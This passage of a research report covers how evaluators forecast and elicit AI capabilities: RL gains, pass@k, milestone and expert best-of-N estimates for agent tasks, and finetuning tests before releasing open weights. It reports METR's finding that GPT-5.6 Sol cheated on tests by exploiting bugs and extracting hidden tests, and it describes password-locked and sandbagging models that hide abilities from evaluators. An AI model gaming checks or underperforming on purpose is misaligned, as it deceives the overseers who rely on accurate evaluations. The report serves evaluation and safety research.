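Gains are even harder to predict for individual problems. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) studied two base models with 1.5 billion parameters and 18 further-trained versions of them, most of them released by other groups after RL. On each of more than a thousand competition problems, Duan sampled the base models up to 256 times and the trained versions 64 times. The analysis covers problems that a base model solved at least once but in less than about 10% of samples.

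Although the groups had used different data and algorithms, their models tended to improve on the same problems. From the agreement between runs, Duan calculated that a perfect predictor would have a correlation of about 0.9 with the average gain. The base model's pass rate had a correlation of only 0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other.

If RL multiplied every problem's odds of success by the same constant, the pass rate should have been a better predictor than it was. Part of the shortfall is due to the narrow range, since every problem in the analysis started with a low pass rate and 1 success in 256 is hard to distinguish from 3. But the factor must also vary a lot between problems. Duan tried other signals available before training, such as the probability the base model gave to a correct solution written by a larger model, and the larger model's own pass rate. The best of these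 signals or combinations of them explained 30% of the predictable variation for one base model and 24% for the other.

A version of the same base model that somebody else had already trained was a better predictor. Duan held out each run in turn and compared the predictors' correlations with that run's gains.

| Predictor of gains in a new run | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
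|---|---|---|
| Best signal from the base model | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Pass rate of a larger model | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| All signals combined | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Gains of one existing trained version | 0.52 | 0.34 |

Some of this advantage is an artefact. A gain is the pass rate after training minus the pass rate before, so an error in estimating the earlier rate shifts both versions' gains in the same direction. When Duan used separate samples for the two gains, the existing version's correlation fell to 0.37 for the first model and 0.28 for the second. The best base-model signal had correlations of 0.28 and 0.16, so the existing version was still the better predictor, but by a smaller margin.

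An existing RL-trained version only helps if it comes from the same base model. On problems that both base models could sometimes solve, the correlation between their average gains was 0.25. A forecaster of frontier capabilities can't use this method, because nobody has yet put the new base model through RL.

Duan's results do not necessarily conflict with those of Kang and colleagues, who predicted a final score averaged over many problems. Duan found final accuracy much easier to predict than gains, with the available signals explaining 54% and 58% of its predictable variation. A model's final accuracy on a problem depends partly on how good it was before training, and averaging over a benchmark cancels many of the errors on single problems. A forecast of the overall score can therefore be good even when nobody can predict which problems the model will solve.

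### When no sample succeeds

Evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities will often find that none of their samples succeeds. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) examined what RL can do in that case, using an artificial task in which all the necessary skills were known. The models had to apply a sequence of two to four operations to a five-digit string. One operation moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit, modulo 10. Each sequence used both operations.

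Qu first finetuned three small models on the two operations separately, until they performed each one almost perfectly. Qu then trained some versions on 100 or 300 examples that combined the operations. Before giving every version the same RL training, Qu sampled each one 64 times on each of 150 new problems. Each cell in the table gives pass@64 before RL, followed by pass@1 after it.

| Finetuning before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
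|---|---|---|---|
| Separate operations only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Plus 100 combined examples | 18% → 45% | 63% → 98% | 7% → 31% |
| Plus 300 combined examples | 89% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 53% → 87% |

The two Qwen models knew both operations but never sampled a complete correct solution to the test problems, and their pass rate stayed at zero after RL. With a modest number of examples combining the operations, they sampled some correct solutions, and RL then raised the pass rate greatly.

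Overall, pass@64 before RL predicted scores after RL well. Of the 18 versions, which include those that had learned only one of the operations separately, nine had some success before RL. Ranking these nine by pass@64 gives the same order as ranking them by their scores after RL, except that one neighbouring pair is reversed. Eight of the other nine still scored zero after RL.

The exception was Gemma, which went from no successes in 9,600 samples before RL to 48% after it. Qu found in the training records that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If each of those was a single success, the average pass rate was about 1 in 20,000, and 9,600 samples from the test problems would contain no success about 64% of the time. The test was too small to detect what RL went on to amplify. Over many rounds of training, RL would have had to multiply the odds of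 success by about 20,000 to get from that rate to 48%. Evaluators should therefore sample the training problems as well as the test problems, and take closer to as many samples as the RL run will.

A similar problem arises with factual questions. Yang and colleagues grouped their training questions by the number of correct answers in 128 samples and trained on each group separately, with equal amounts of data. Training on questions with no correct answers produced 83% of the improvement from the full training set, compared with 70% for questions with a moderate number and 31% for those with a large number. Correct answers to the first group were rare at first but did appear during training. A developer who discards every question the model never answers correctly in a preliminary test could lose the most useful ones.

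This only works if the model's samples include enough successes. RL produced no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions on which the models started with 4% to 5% accuracy.

### Does RL only sharpen?

Researchers disagree about whether RL can take a model beyond what it could already do with enough attempts. Matrenok and colleagues call training "sharpening" when it concentrates probability on solutions that are already readily available. If RL only sharpens, a base model's pass@k at very large k is a ceiling on what RL can achieve. If RL does more than that, evaluators who treat pass@k as a ceiling will underestimate the trained model.

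Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after RL over a wide range of k, the number of attempts. According to Qu's summary, the trained models did much better with one attempt, but the base models often caught up when both had many. Yang and colleagues' experiments with factual questions fit this pattern. Their models did as well with one or two attempts after RL as with 16 or 32 before it, and most of the difference between the models before and after RL had gone by 256 attempts.

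According to Matrenok and colleagues, the base model overtakes the trained model at large k in some comparisons. The odds formula can't produce this reversal, because it raises every pass rate that is above zero and below one. Training must therefore have lowered the pass rate on some problems. Suppose a base model has pass rates of 30% and 1% on two problems, and RL changes these to 90% and 0%. The average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but the average pass@100 falls from 82% to 50%.

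By contrast, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported that RL expands what a model can solve if training lasts long enough. In later experiments, researchers controlled what the model knew beforehand. Qu describes one by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), who taught models two functions separately and withheld their combination. RL taught the models to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings.

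Bansal and colleagues argue that the usual order of training causes the sharpening. When they ran RL directly on a pretrained checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K rose. When they first finetuned the checkpoint on worked solutions, pass@32 rose during finetuning and fell slightly during RL. They suggest that the finetuned model had already seen solutions to the same questions, so RL refined those instead of finding new ones.

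The second result is good evidence that finetuning beforehand changes what RL does. The first is weaker evidence that RL creates new abilities, because 32 attempts are not many. A model with a pass rate of 0.001 has a 3% chance of solving a problem in 32 attempts. If RL multiplies the odds of success on each attempt by 100, that chance rises to 95%, although the model could solve the problem all along. The same objection applies to the increases in pass@64 that Qu found. Sampling can't distinguish a pass rate of zero from a very small one, so it is very hard to show this way that RL created an ability.

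Duan's study doesn't settle the matter either, because it considered only problems that the base model had solved at least once. On those problems, the ProRL model's gains largely agreed with those of the other runs.

Qu argues that the question has no general answer because the effect of RL depends on the state of the model. If the model already produces complete solutions regularly, RL mostly makes them more frequent. If it has the separate skills but rarely combines them, RL may teach the combination, provided that the model sometimes succeeds. This explains most of the conflicting results, although Qu concedes that the experiments don't show that testing the separate skills gives better predictions than pass@k alone. Some of the small models hardly ever performed one of the operations when asked to do only that, yet used it correctly within longer solutions.

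For forecasting, it seems safest to use pass@k as an estimate of what RL will achieve, not as an upper limit. The Gemma result rules out pass@k as an upper limit at any sampling budget evaluators normally use.

### Lucky answers

All comparisons at large k are open to the objection that most maths benchmarks check only the final answer, so lucky guesses count as correct. Answers to the AIME, an American competition that Kang and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random would have a 6% chance of being right at least once in 64 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. Some of the base models' apparent ability at large k could come from such guesses, which would make the evidence for sharpening weaker than it looks.

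Luck can also distort a ranking of candidates for RL. If all the candidates guess in the same way, lucky successes have little effect on the ranking. But a model whose answers vary more will hit the right number by chance more often, so its pass@k will overstate its reasoning ability. The high correlations Kang and colleagues found suggest that this is not a serious problem at k = 64, but it becomes more serious as k grows.

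One remedy, as with PassUntil, is to read some of the answers. Qu proposes checking the reasoning in a random sample of the base model's successes, as Yue and colleagues did, and reporting the share that reached the right answer by accident. The pass rate has to be corrected before pass@k is calculated. If half of a model's successes on a problem with a pass rate of 1% are accidental, its true pass@100 is 39%, not 63%. A random sample of successes will come mostly from easy problems, where accidents matter least, so drawing a fixed number from each level of difficulty would be better.

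A stricter measure counts an attempt as correct only if every step is correct. Qu could check this with a program, because each step of the digit task has one right result. The RL training used the same standard for its rewards. Ordinary maths problems have many valid solutions, so somebody has to judge the reasoning, and a person can't read 256 solutions to every problem. A language model can, but its mistakes distort the results when k is large. If it wrongly approves one bad solution in 1,000, a model that never solves a problem will still appear to have solved it in 63% of tests with 1,000 attempts.

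Evaluators can avoid some of this by leaving out multiple-choice questions and preferring tasks with answers that are hard to guess, such as formal proofs or programs with thorough tests.

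## Estimating success on long agent tasks with expert-selected samples

Long agent tasks are hard to pass by guessing, but repeated sampling often finds no successes on them. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as a terminal where it can run commands, and it may need dozens of steps to finish a task. An agent that gets everything right except the last step scores zero, the same as one that fails immediately. Each additional attempt also takes the compute of a full run.

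*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) proposed two ways to estimate an agent's success rate on long tasks. One multiplies the agent's success rates between milestones. In the other, expert best-of-N, a person chooses among the agent's proposed actions, and the amount of choosing is converted into a probability. Both estimate how often the present model would succeed unaided, not what a later model could do. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods against directly measured success rates.

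### Multiplying success rates between milestones

The evaluator divides the task into milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order, and tests each stage separately. The agent starts each stage as if it had already completed the earlier ones, either from a solution written by a person or from a copy of a run that got that far. With n milestones, the estimate is

$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1} P(M_{i+1}\mid M_i)$$

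Suppose a task has three milestones and the agent passes each one 10% of the time, so it completes the task once in 1,000 runs. An evaluator who does 100 full runs has a 90% chance of seeing no success, and the standard deviation of the estimated success rate is three times the true rate. If the evaluator instead does 100 runs from each milestone, about ten succeed at each, and multiplying the three measured pass rates gives an estimate with a standard deviation of about half the true rate.

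Phuong and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on the success rate, which they could do even when the agent never passed a milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) notes that two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of the four milestones in a task called "Implement paper", and that the reported bound on their success rate was below 1 in 2,700. The calculation starts by assuming that every pass rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely at each milestone. After ten failures at each, the average estimate is 1/12 for one milestone and about 1 in 21,000 for all four. If the evaluator had divided the same task into eight milestones and seen ten failures at each, the estimate for the whole task would have been 1 in 430 million. A very low figure can therefore partly reflect the number of milestones the evaluator chose.

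The bound also covers only a single attempt, but an agent in use may try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the risk then depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Let p be the pass rate at each of four milestones and B the number of attempts, where each try at a milestone counts as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing is roughly Bp^4 when p is small. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, the chance is roughly (Bp)^4/24, which grows much faster with B. From the 40 failures on "Implement paper", they could conclude with 97.5% confidence that the risk stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts in the first case, but only for up to 10 in the second. Agents that can save files between attempts are probably closer to the second case.

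### Converting an expert's choices into a probability

In expert best-of-N, the model proposes N actions at each step, and the evaluator sorts them by the probability the model gave them. An expert then picks the first one that seems likely to make progress.

Choosing one of N equally likely options takes log₂N bits of information. Suppose an agent completes a ten-step task with an expert's help. Eight steps need no selection, but the expert picks the best of 8 proposals at one step and the best of 16 at another. The expert then supplies 3 + 4 = 7 bits, which implies that the agent's unaided success rate is 2^−7, or 1 in 128. This estimate is correct if one proposal in 8 works at the first difficult step, one in 16 works at the second, and any proposal works at the other steps.

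The formula that Phuong and colleagues used is harsher. As Højmark and colleagues describe it, picking the action in position i costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, so the estimate for a run with k steps is

$$P(\text{task}) \approx \prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}$$

The weight for position k is 1/(k(k + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and the weights sum to 1 over all positions. If the expert's choices in the example were in positions 8 and 16, those steps add 6.2 and 8.1 bits. Each of the eight steps without selection adds 1 bit, because the first position has a weight of 1/2. The total is 22.3 bits, which implies a success rate of about 1 in 5 million instead of 1 in 128.

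### The test against measured success rates

Højmark and colleagues used ten tasks that agents could complete often enough to measure their success rate directly. The tasks included debugging a program, analysing a data file and following puzzles through a series of folders. Some came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo the other four. The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times for each milestone. For expert best-of-N, they did three runs per task with 16 proposals at each step.

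Strict grading of the full runs required the correct value at every milestone in the right order, as the milestone method assumes. Outcome grading of the same runs required only a correct final answer.

| Task | Milestones | Full runs, strict | Full runs, final answer only | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent_script | 2 | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| debugging_program | 2 | 30% | 40% | 36% | 5.0% |
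| marathon_pace | 2 | 20% | 25% | 18% | 0.0% |
| collatz_sequence | 3 | 72% | 76% | 67% | 13.8% |
| secret_santa | 3 | 38% | 48% | 32% | 1.7% |
| scavenger_hunt | 5 | 46% | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| food_sales | 2 | 73% | 95% | 77% | 5.5% |
| fibonacci_square | 3 | 27% | 29% | 25% | 1.7% |
| freon_volume | 2 | 58% | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| double_then_double | 8 | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Average | | 46% | 58% | 44% | 3% |

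The milestone method worked well under strict grading, where the measured success rate was outside the method's 97.5% interval on only one task. Under outcome grading, which is closer to what matters in practice, the measured rate was above the interval on seven of the ten tasks. Two of those seven rates were above it by less than 2 percentage points, which could be noise in the 100 full runs. But the estimates for freon_volume and scavenger_hunt were 35 and 40 points too low.

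Expert best-of-N underestimated success on every task, and by more than a factor of ten on seven of them under outcome grading. This happened even though the researchers left out runs that failed despite the expert's help, which should have raised the estimates. Such underestimates are dangerous when an agent should not be able to do the task.

Most of the error seems to come from the easy steps. In double_then_double, the agent submits 1, doubles it, submits the result and continues. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%. That is about 1/256, the formula's result when the expert accepts the first proposal at eight steps in a row. The formula is much more accurate at hard steps. If useful proposals are scattered at random through a long list, the first useful one has an average weight of 0.0096 when one proposal in 100 is useful and 0.083 when one in ten is, but only 0.31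 when half are and 0.5 when all are.

No other conversion from total bits to probability would fix this. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding a trivial step, such as printing "hello world", raises the total number of bits without making the task harder. An easy task with enough trivial steps therefore has the same total as a hard one. They also had the expert count how many of ten proposals would make progress, and used that share as the step's success rate. These estimates averaged 41%, close to the 46% under strict grading, so the expert's judgement was probably not the main problem.

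The bits may still be useful for comparing two models on the same task, since easy steps add equally to both totals. But this works only if the models take about the same number of steps. A model that works in smaller steps would add more bits to its total and look less capable than it is.

### Other routes, recovery and the expert's preferred path

The milestone method covers only one route to a solution. In one task, the milestone was a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. A programmer fixing a large codebase can often start with any of several bugs, so requiring milestones in a fixed order excludes many successful runs.

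Multiplying success rates also ignores recovery from mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a model in which a run is on track, off track or lost. In its example, at each step, an on-track run has a 3% chance of going off track, while an off-track run has a 30% chance of recovering and a 5% chance of being lost. The chance of making no mistake in 50 steps is 0.97^50, or 22%, but the chance of being on track at the end is 76%.

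*When to Intervene?* found that agents corrected 66 of 201 errors on web tasks without help, usually within a few steps.

 

*When to Intervene?* (2026) recorded recoveries that took up to 48 steps on web tasks, so a short time limit would miss some of them. On 22 tasks in *Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark of scientific imaging problems, Claude Opus 4.6 had a sound plan but failed the tests of individual components. It still completed 8 of those tasks because error messages during the full run helped it correct its code. Multiplying the component results would have given an estimated success rate of zero on all 22.

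*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on a larger scale. It gave 19 models chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks that involved calls to simulated web services. Multiplying the pass rates on single subtasks predicted 41% success on the longest chains, but the models achieved 74%. Both figures exclude two groups of chains, which included many that no model passed. Part of the gap comes from grading, because a chain's checks cover the final answer but only some of the earlier results. Wan and colleagues also suggest that a model that handles the early subtasks tends to handle the later ones, so failures cluster in certain runs instead of occurring independently.

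The product can also be too high. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) notes that handing work from one step to the next can introduce failures that tests of separate steps miss. Starting a step from a human solution may also inflate the estimate if that solution is better than anything the agent would have produced. When Højmark's group restarted the second stage of agent_script from the agent's own poor work, the estimate was 0.1%, below the 1% measured under strict grading. Restarting from a human solution raised it to 4.3%, which was too high.

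Multiplying per-step success rates is safest when the steps are nearly identical, but few tasks that worry evaluators are that uniform. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used one uniform task, a disk-moving puzzle. It estimated the success rate per step from a random sample of steps and found that the error rate stayed stable as the number of disks grew.

An expert adds a further bias by favouring one path. Suppose 4 of 16 proposals would work, but the expert recognises only the one in ninth place. The formula gives that step a weight of 1/90, although the agent would choose a workable action a quarter of the time. An expert who can see the whole task can also bias the estimate upward, because they may choose actions that make the later steps easier than they would be for the agent alone.

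### Checks that agents can game

All these estimates assume that an agent that passes a check has done the work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that this assumption failed badly for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

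| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Under the usual rule, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting cheating as success would have raised the estimate more than twentyfold. Counting it as failure can be too strict, since a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if there had been no shortcut. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

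When a surrogate counts passed checks, its measured pass rate is the rate of real solutions plus the rate of undetected cheating. Repeated sampling magnifies the cheating term, much as it magnifies the errors of an imperfect reward model. Multiplying pass rates across milestones also compounds the error. If an agent honestly passes each of four milestones in 10% of runs and cheats undetected in another 5%, the estimate is about five times the true rate.

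Cheating can also distort a forecast for a later model. If newer models cheat more often, their scores will rise faster than their ability, and a curve fitted to those scores will continue the wrong trend. METR adds that the prompt and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators could get different trends from the same models. Evaluators should at least report the results with cheating counted as a success and as a failure, then close the loopholes and run the affected tasks again.

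Automatic tests catch some flaws in a grader but not all. Before using a subtask, Wan and colleagues confirmed that its grader failed an agent that did nothing, passed the reference solution and failed a corrupted version of that solution. A reviewer then tried to defeat the finished graders and found six exploits, which the researchers fixed. Dividing a task into more milestones gives an agent more checks to exploit, because each milestone needs its own check. Expert best-of-N may be less vulnerable, since a person reads the proposed actions and can reject a cheat if they recognise it.

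### Predicting the outcome from part of a run

Later researchers have tried to predict whether a run will succeed before it finishes. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun et al., 2026) trained classifiers on more than 21,000 finished runs from three agent benchmarks. The inputs included the agent's actions, error messages and, where available, overlap with the reference solution. For agents outside the training data, stopping a run as soon as a classifier predicted the outcome with high confidence saved 13% to 26% of the steps, and 89% to 97% of the predictions were correct. On SWE-bench Verified, stopping early changed the agents' success rates by an average of only 1.1 percentage points.

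The method lowers the cost of testing a new agent on an old benchmark. But it needs labelled runs by other agents on the same benchmark, so it can't be trained to recognise success on a dangerous task that no agent has yet completed.

High accuracy may also come from recognising hard tasks instead of failing runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that uses only these success rates gets an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, although it cannot distinguish between runs of the same task. When successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model were compared, early predictions had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Stopping runs early became worthwhile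 at an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

When an agent rarely succeeds, an evaluator can't simply pick out the promising runs by reading their first few steps. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that uncertainty partway through a research task doesn't predict the result well, because an agent on a poor path may switch to a better one, or the reverse. Predictions improve later in a run, but stopping a run then saves less compute.

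Højmark and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from the study of rare events in physics and engineering. In multilevel splitting, for example, the evaluator starts many runs, repeatedly copies the ones that have made the most progress and drops the rest, and multiplies the shares that survive each round. This resembles the milestone method, but it can use a general progress score instead of a fixed list of subtasks, so runs that take an unexpected route can still count. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applied a version of this to rare language-model behaviours and got fewer estimates of exactly zero than ordinary sampling did. Using it on long agent tasks would require a progress score that works for many routes and that the agent can't game.

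## Finetuning tests in decisions about releasing models

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can finetune them, so developers who publish weights need to test what other people could train the model to do, as well as what it can do as released. The target is the model after someone else has finetuned it, and the surrogate is the developer's own attempt at that finetuning before release.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

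In August 2025, OpenAI released two models with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues finetuned the larger model to be as capable as possible at potentially dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They did not release the finetuned versions. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category of risk that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far below the level of concern and they doubted that some extra training would change that.

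The study simulated an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers mainly used RL, with OpenAI's own training methods.

They judged the results against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They mainly compared the finetuned model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. For biology, they also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

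| Tests | Finetuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Four internal biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on three | Level or slightly better on three, clearly better on one |
| Four outside biology tests | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking challenges | 3 points worse | Not compared |
| Simulated attacks on whole networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

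In biology, finetuning raised the scores substantially, partly because the model stopped declining to answer and partly because it became more capable. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, finetuning made little difference, and the improvement on professional challenges was within the margin of error. Most failures came from the model's general weaknesses as an agent, such as poor time management, which more training on hacking challenges did not fix.

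Wallace and colleagues also fitted a curve to pass@k and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 16 attempts per challenge, so the estimate is probably an extrapolation of more than twentyfold, and very uncertain.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the finetuned model did not reach the High capability level in either domain. OpenAI also concluded that releasing the original model would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. According to Wallace and colleagues, these findings contributed to the decision to release it.

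The first conclusion depends on how far o3 was below the threshold. OpenAI was already treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the finetuned gpt-oss may have been only slightly below the threshold.

The second conclusion depended partly on timing. SecureBio, a non-profit that ran the outside biology tests, found that the finetuned model generally did better than DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the testing, and in follow-up tests, OpenAI found them competitive with the finetuned model. OpenAI finetuned only gpt-oss, which probably exaggerated its lead over the other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach High without any single release seeming to matter much.

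A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive not to finetune it too well, so outside review is important. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations about the study. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added training data on debugging laboratory protocols and a new test based on protocols not available online.

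### Testing finetuning on abilities hidden on purpose

Nobody knows how well gpt-oss could perform with the best possible finetuning, so we can't tell how close OpenAI came to that limit. Researchers can study this problem with models whose abilities they have deliberately hidden. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well only if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do. The researchers then tried to reach that score without the password by finetuning the model.

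The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters on programming, competition maths, explaining errors in code, and MMLU. On the first three tasks, which require long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information.

Finetuning on one subject where the model hid its ability usually restored its performance on the other such subjects, even when each had its own password. But finetuning on a subject where the model had never hidden its ability did little to restore performance elsewhere.

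The password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues built may be easier to unlock than a model that conceals an ability for other reasons. The researchers hid the abilities by finetuning pretrained models, and further finetuning can often undo such changes easily. The same training taught the models to do the task well with the password, which may have made the ability easier to bring out. In a smaller experiment with an artificial task, models that had learned to hide the ability from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock.

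*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, run at the UK AI Security Institute. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged (concealed abilities during evaluations), and another team tried to identify those two. Finetuning on a single correct demonstration of the relevant task restored full performance in both, although the researchers did not confirm this for one of them until after the game.

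Methods other than finetuning can recover hidden abilities. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, changed a few of a model's internal values to match those it has when it answers honestly. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance, about as much as finetuning. But they obtained the honest values by using the password, which an outside evaluator would not have.

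Le and colleagues responded to *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), which found that finetuning could recover hidden abilities but that a simpler way of changing a model's internal values could not.

### When finetuning missed the ability

Poor demonstrations can limit what finetuning recovers. When Greenblatt and colleagues finetuned the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than it but often remained far below their scores with the password. Adding more of these demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. The problem will get worse if models surpass the best human experts, because nobody will be able to write demonstrations that show the models' full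 ability.

If evaluators can recognise good answers but not write them, they can use RL instead. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, RL recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code criticism. It did worse on maths, where the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that rarely found a correct solution. When the locked model produced random text, RL had nothing to reinforce, even though the model still had the hidden ability.

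An evaluator can also finetune on the wrong task. Oak, one of Taylor and colleagues' models, hid its ability only on a set of hacking challenges. Training it on a general reasoning test raised its score on that test by 7 points but not its hacking score. During the game, the evaluators ran out of time to finetune on tasks that required software tools and wrongly classified Oak as harmless.

Finetuning can even do worse than a simple prompt. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on two password-locked Mistral models made by Hofstätter's group, one a base model and the other instruction-tuned. The figures below are accuracies, with those for the three training methods averaged over five runs.

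| Method | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% |
| LoRA finetuning | 39% | 21% |
| Full finetuning | 28% | 18% |
| Training only selected attention heads | 52% | 52% |

Training a few attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between positions in the text, recovered far more than full finetuning did, so the low scores came from the finetuning method rather than a lack of ability. Scores from full finetuning of the base model also varied by about 17 points between runs, so an evaluator who did only one run could easily have got an even lower result.

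The choice of training data may explain part of the failure. Niyigaba and colleagues say they took their demonstrations from MMLU, while according to Le and colleagues, Hofstätter's group used questions about hazardous knowledge for its locked models. Greenblatt and colleagues had already found that finetuning works poorly when the training data covers a subject other than the hidden ones.

### What success and failure establish

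If a finetuned model succeeds on new tasks, anyone with similar data, skills and computing power could get the same ability from it. The tasks must be new because a model can learn to pass a test without gaining the ability the test is supposed to measure. In Taylor and colleagues' experiments, training on one winning game of tic-tac-toe raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, but the opponent always played the same way, so the models could repeat the winning moves.

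If finetuning fails to bring out a dangerous ability, this shows only that the data, method and budget tried were not enough. How reassuring the failure is depends on how often the same procedure finds abilities that are known to exist. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that finetuning could bring out a dangerous ability. If the procedure finds such abilities 90% of the time and never gives a false alarm, a failure reduces that chance to about 2%. If it finds them only 40% of the time, the chance is still about 13%.

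Tests on password-locked models can help estimate that detection rate, but only for abilities the model already has. Developers deciding whether to release weights must also consider abilities that others could add. Taylor and colleagues' model Oak scored 13 points higher on the hacking challenges with its password than without it, but finetuning on one demonstration raised its score by 35 points, so finetuning overestimated how much the model was hiding by 22 points. The 35-point improvement is still the relevant figure for a decision about releasing weights, provided it holds up on new challenges. It may be somewhat too high, because the evaluators kept the version that scored best on the same evaluation.

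Finetuning raised the scores of some models that were not hiding any capabilities, in one case by 10 points on GPQA Diamond. It is therefore better for estimating what others could do with a model than for proving that the model hid capabilities.

Wallace and colleagues list several ways their attempt could have fallen short. Their datasets were small and left out some skills, such as finding previously unknown flaws in real software, and their agents had only simple tools. More pretraining on biology might also have helped, since OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the original data, but Wallace and colleagues found some evidence against large gains. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had seen about twice as much biology text, did no better on biology than expected from its general ability.

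### Allowing for later improvements

Elicitation methods improve over time, so a developer that tests a model today needs a safety margin, which means acting before the model reaches the dangerous level. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a new assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as additional computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements in finetuning and other elicitation methods. The margin had to be large enough to keep the model safe until the next assessment.

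On Epoch AI's curve, GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so a fourfold increase adds about 7 points. If 60% on such a test were the dangerous level, the developer would have to act at 53%, or earlier to allow for six months of better elicitation.

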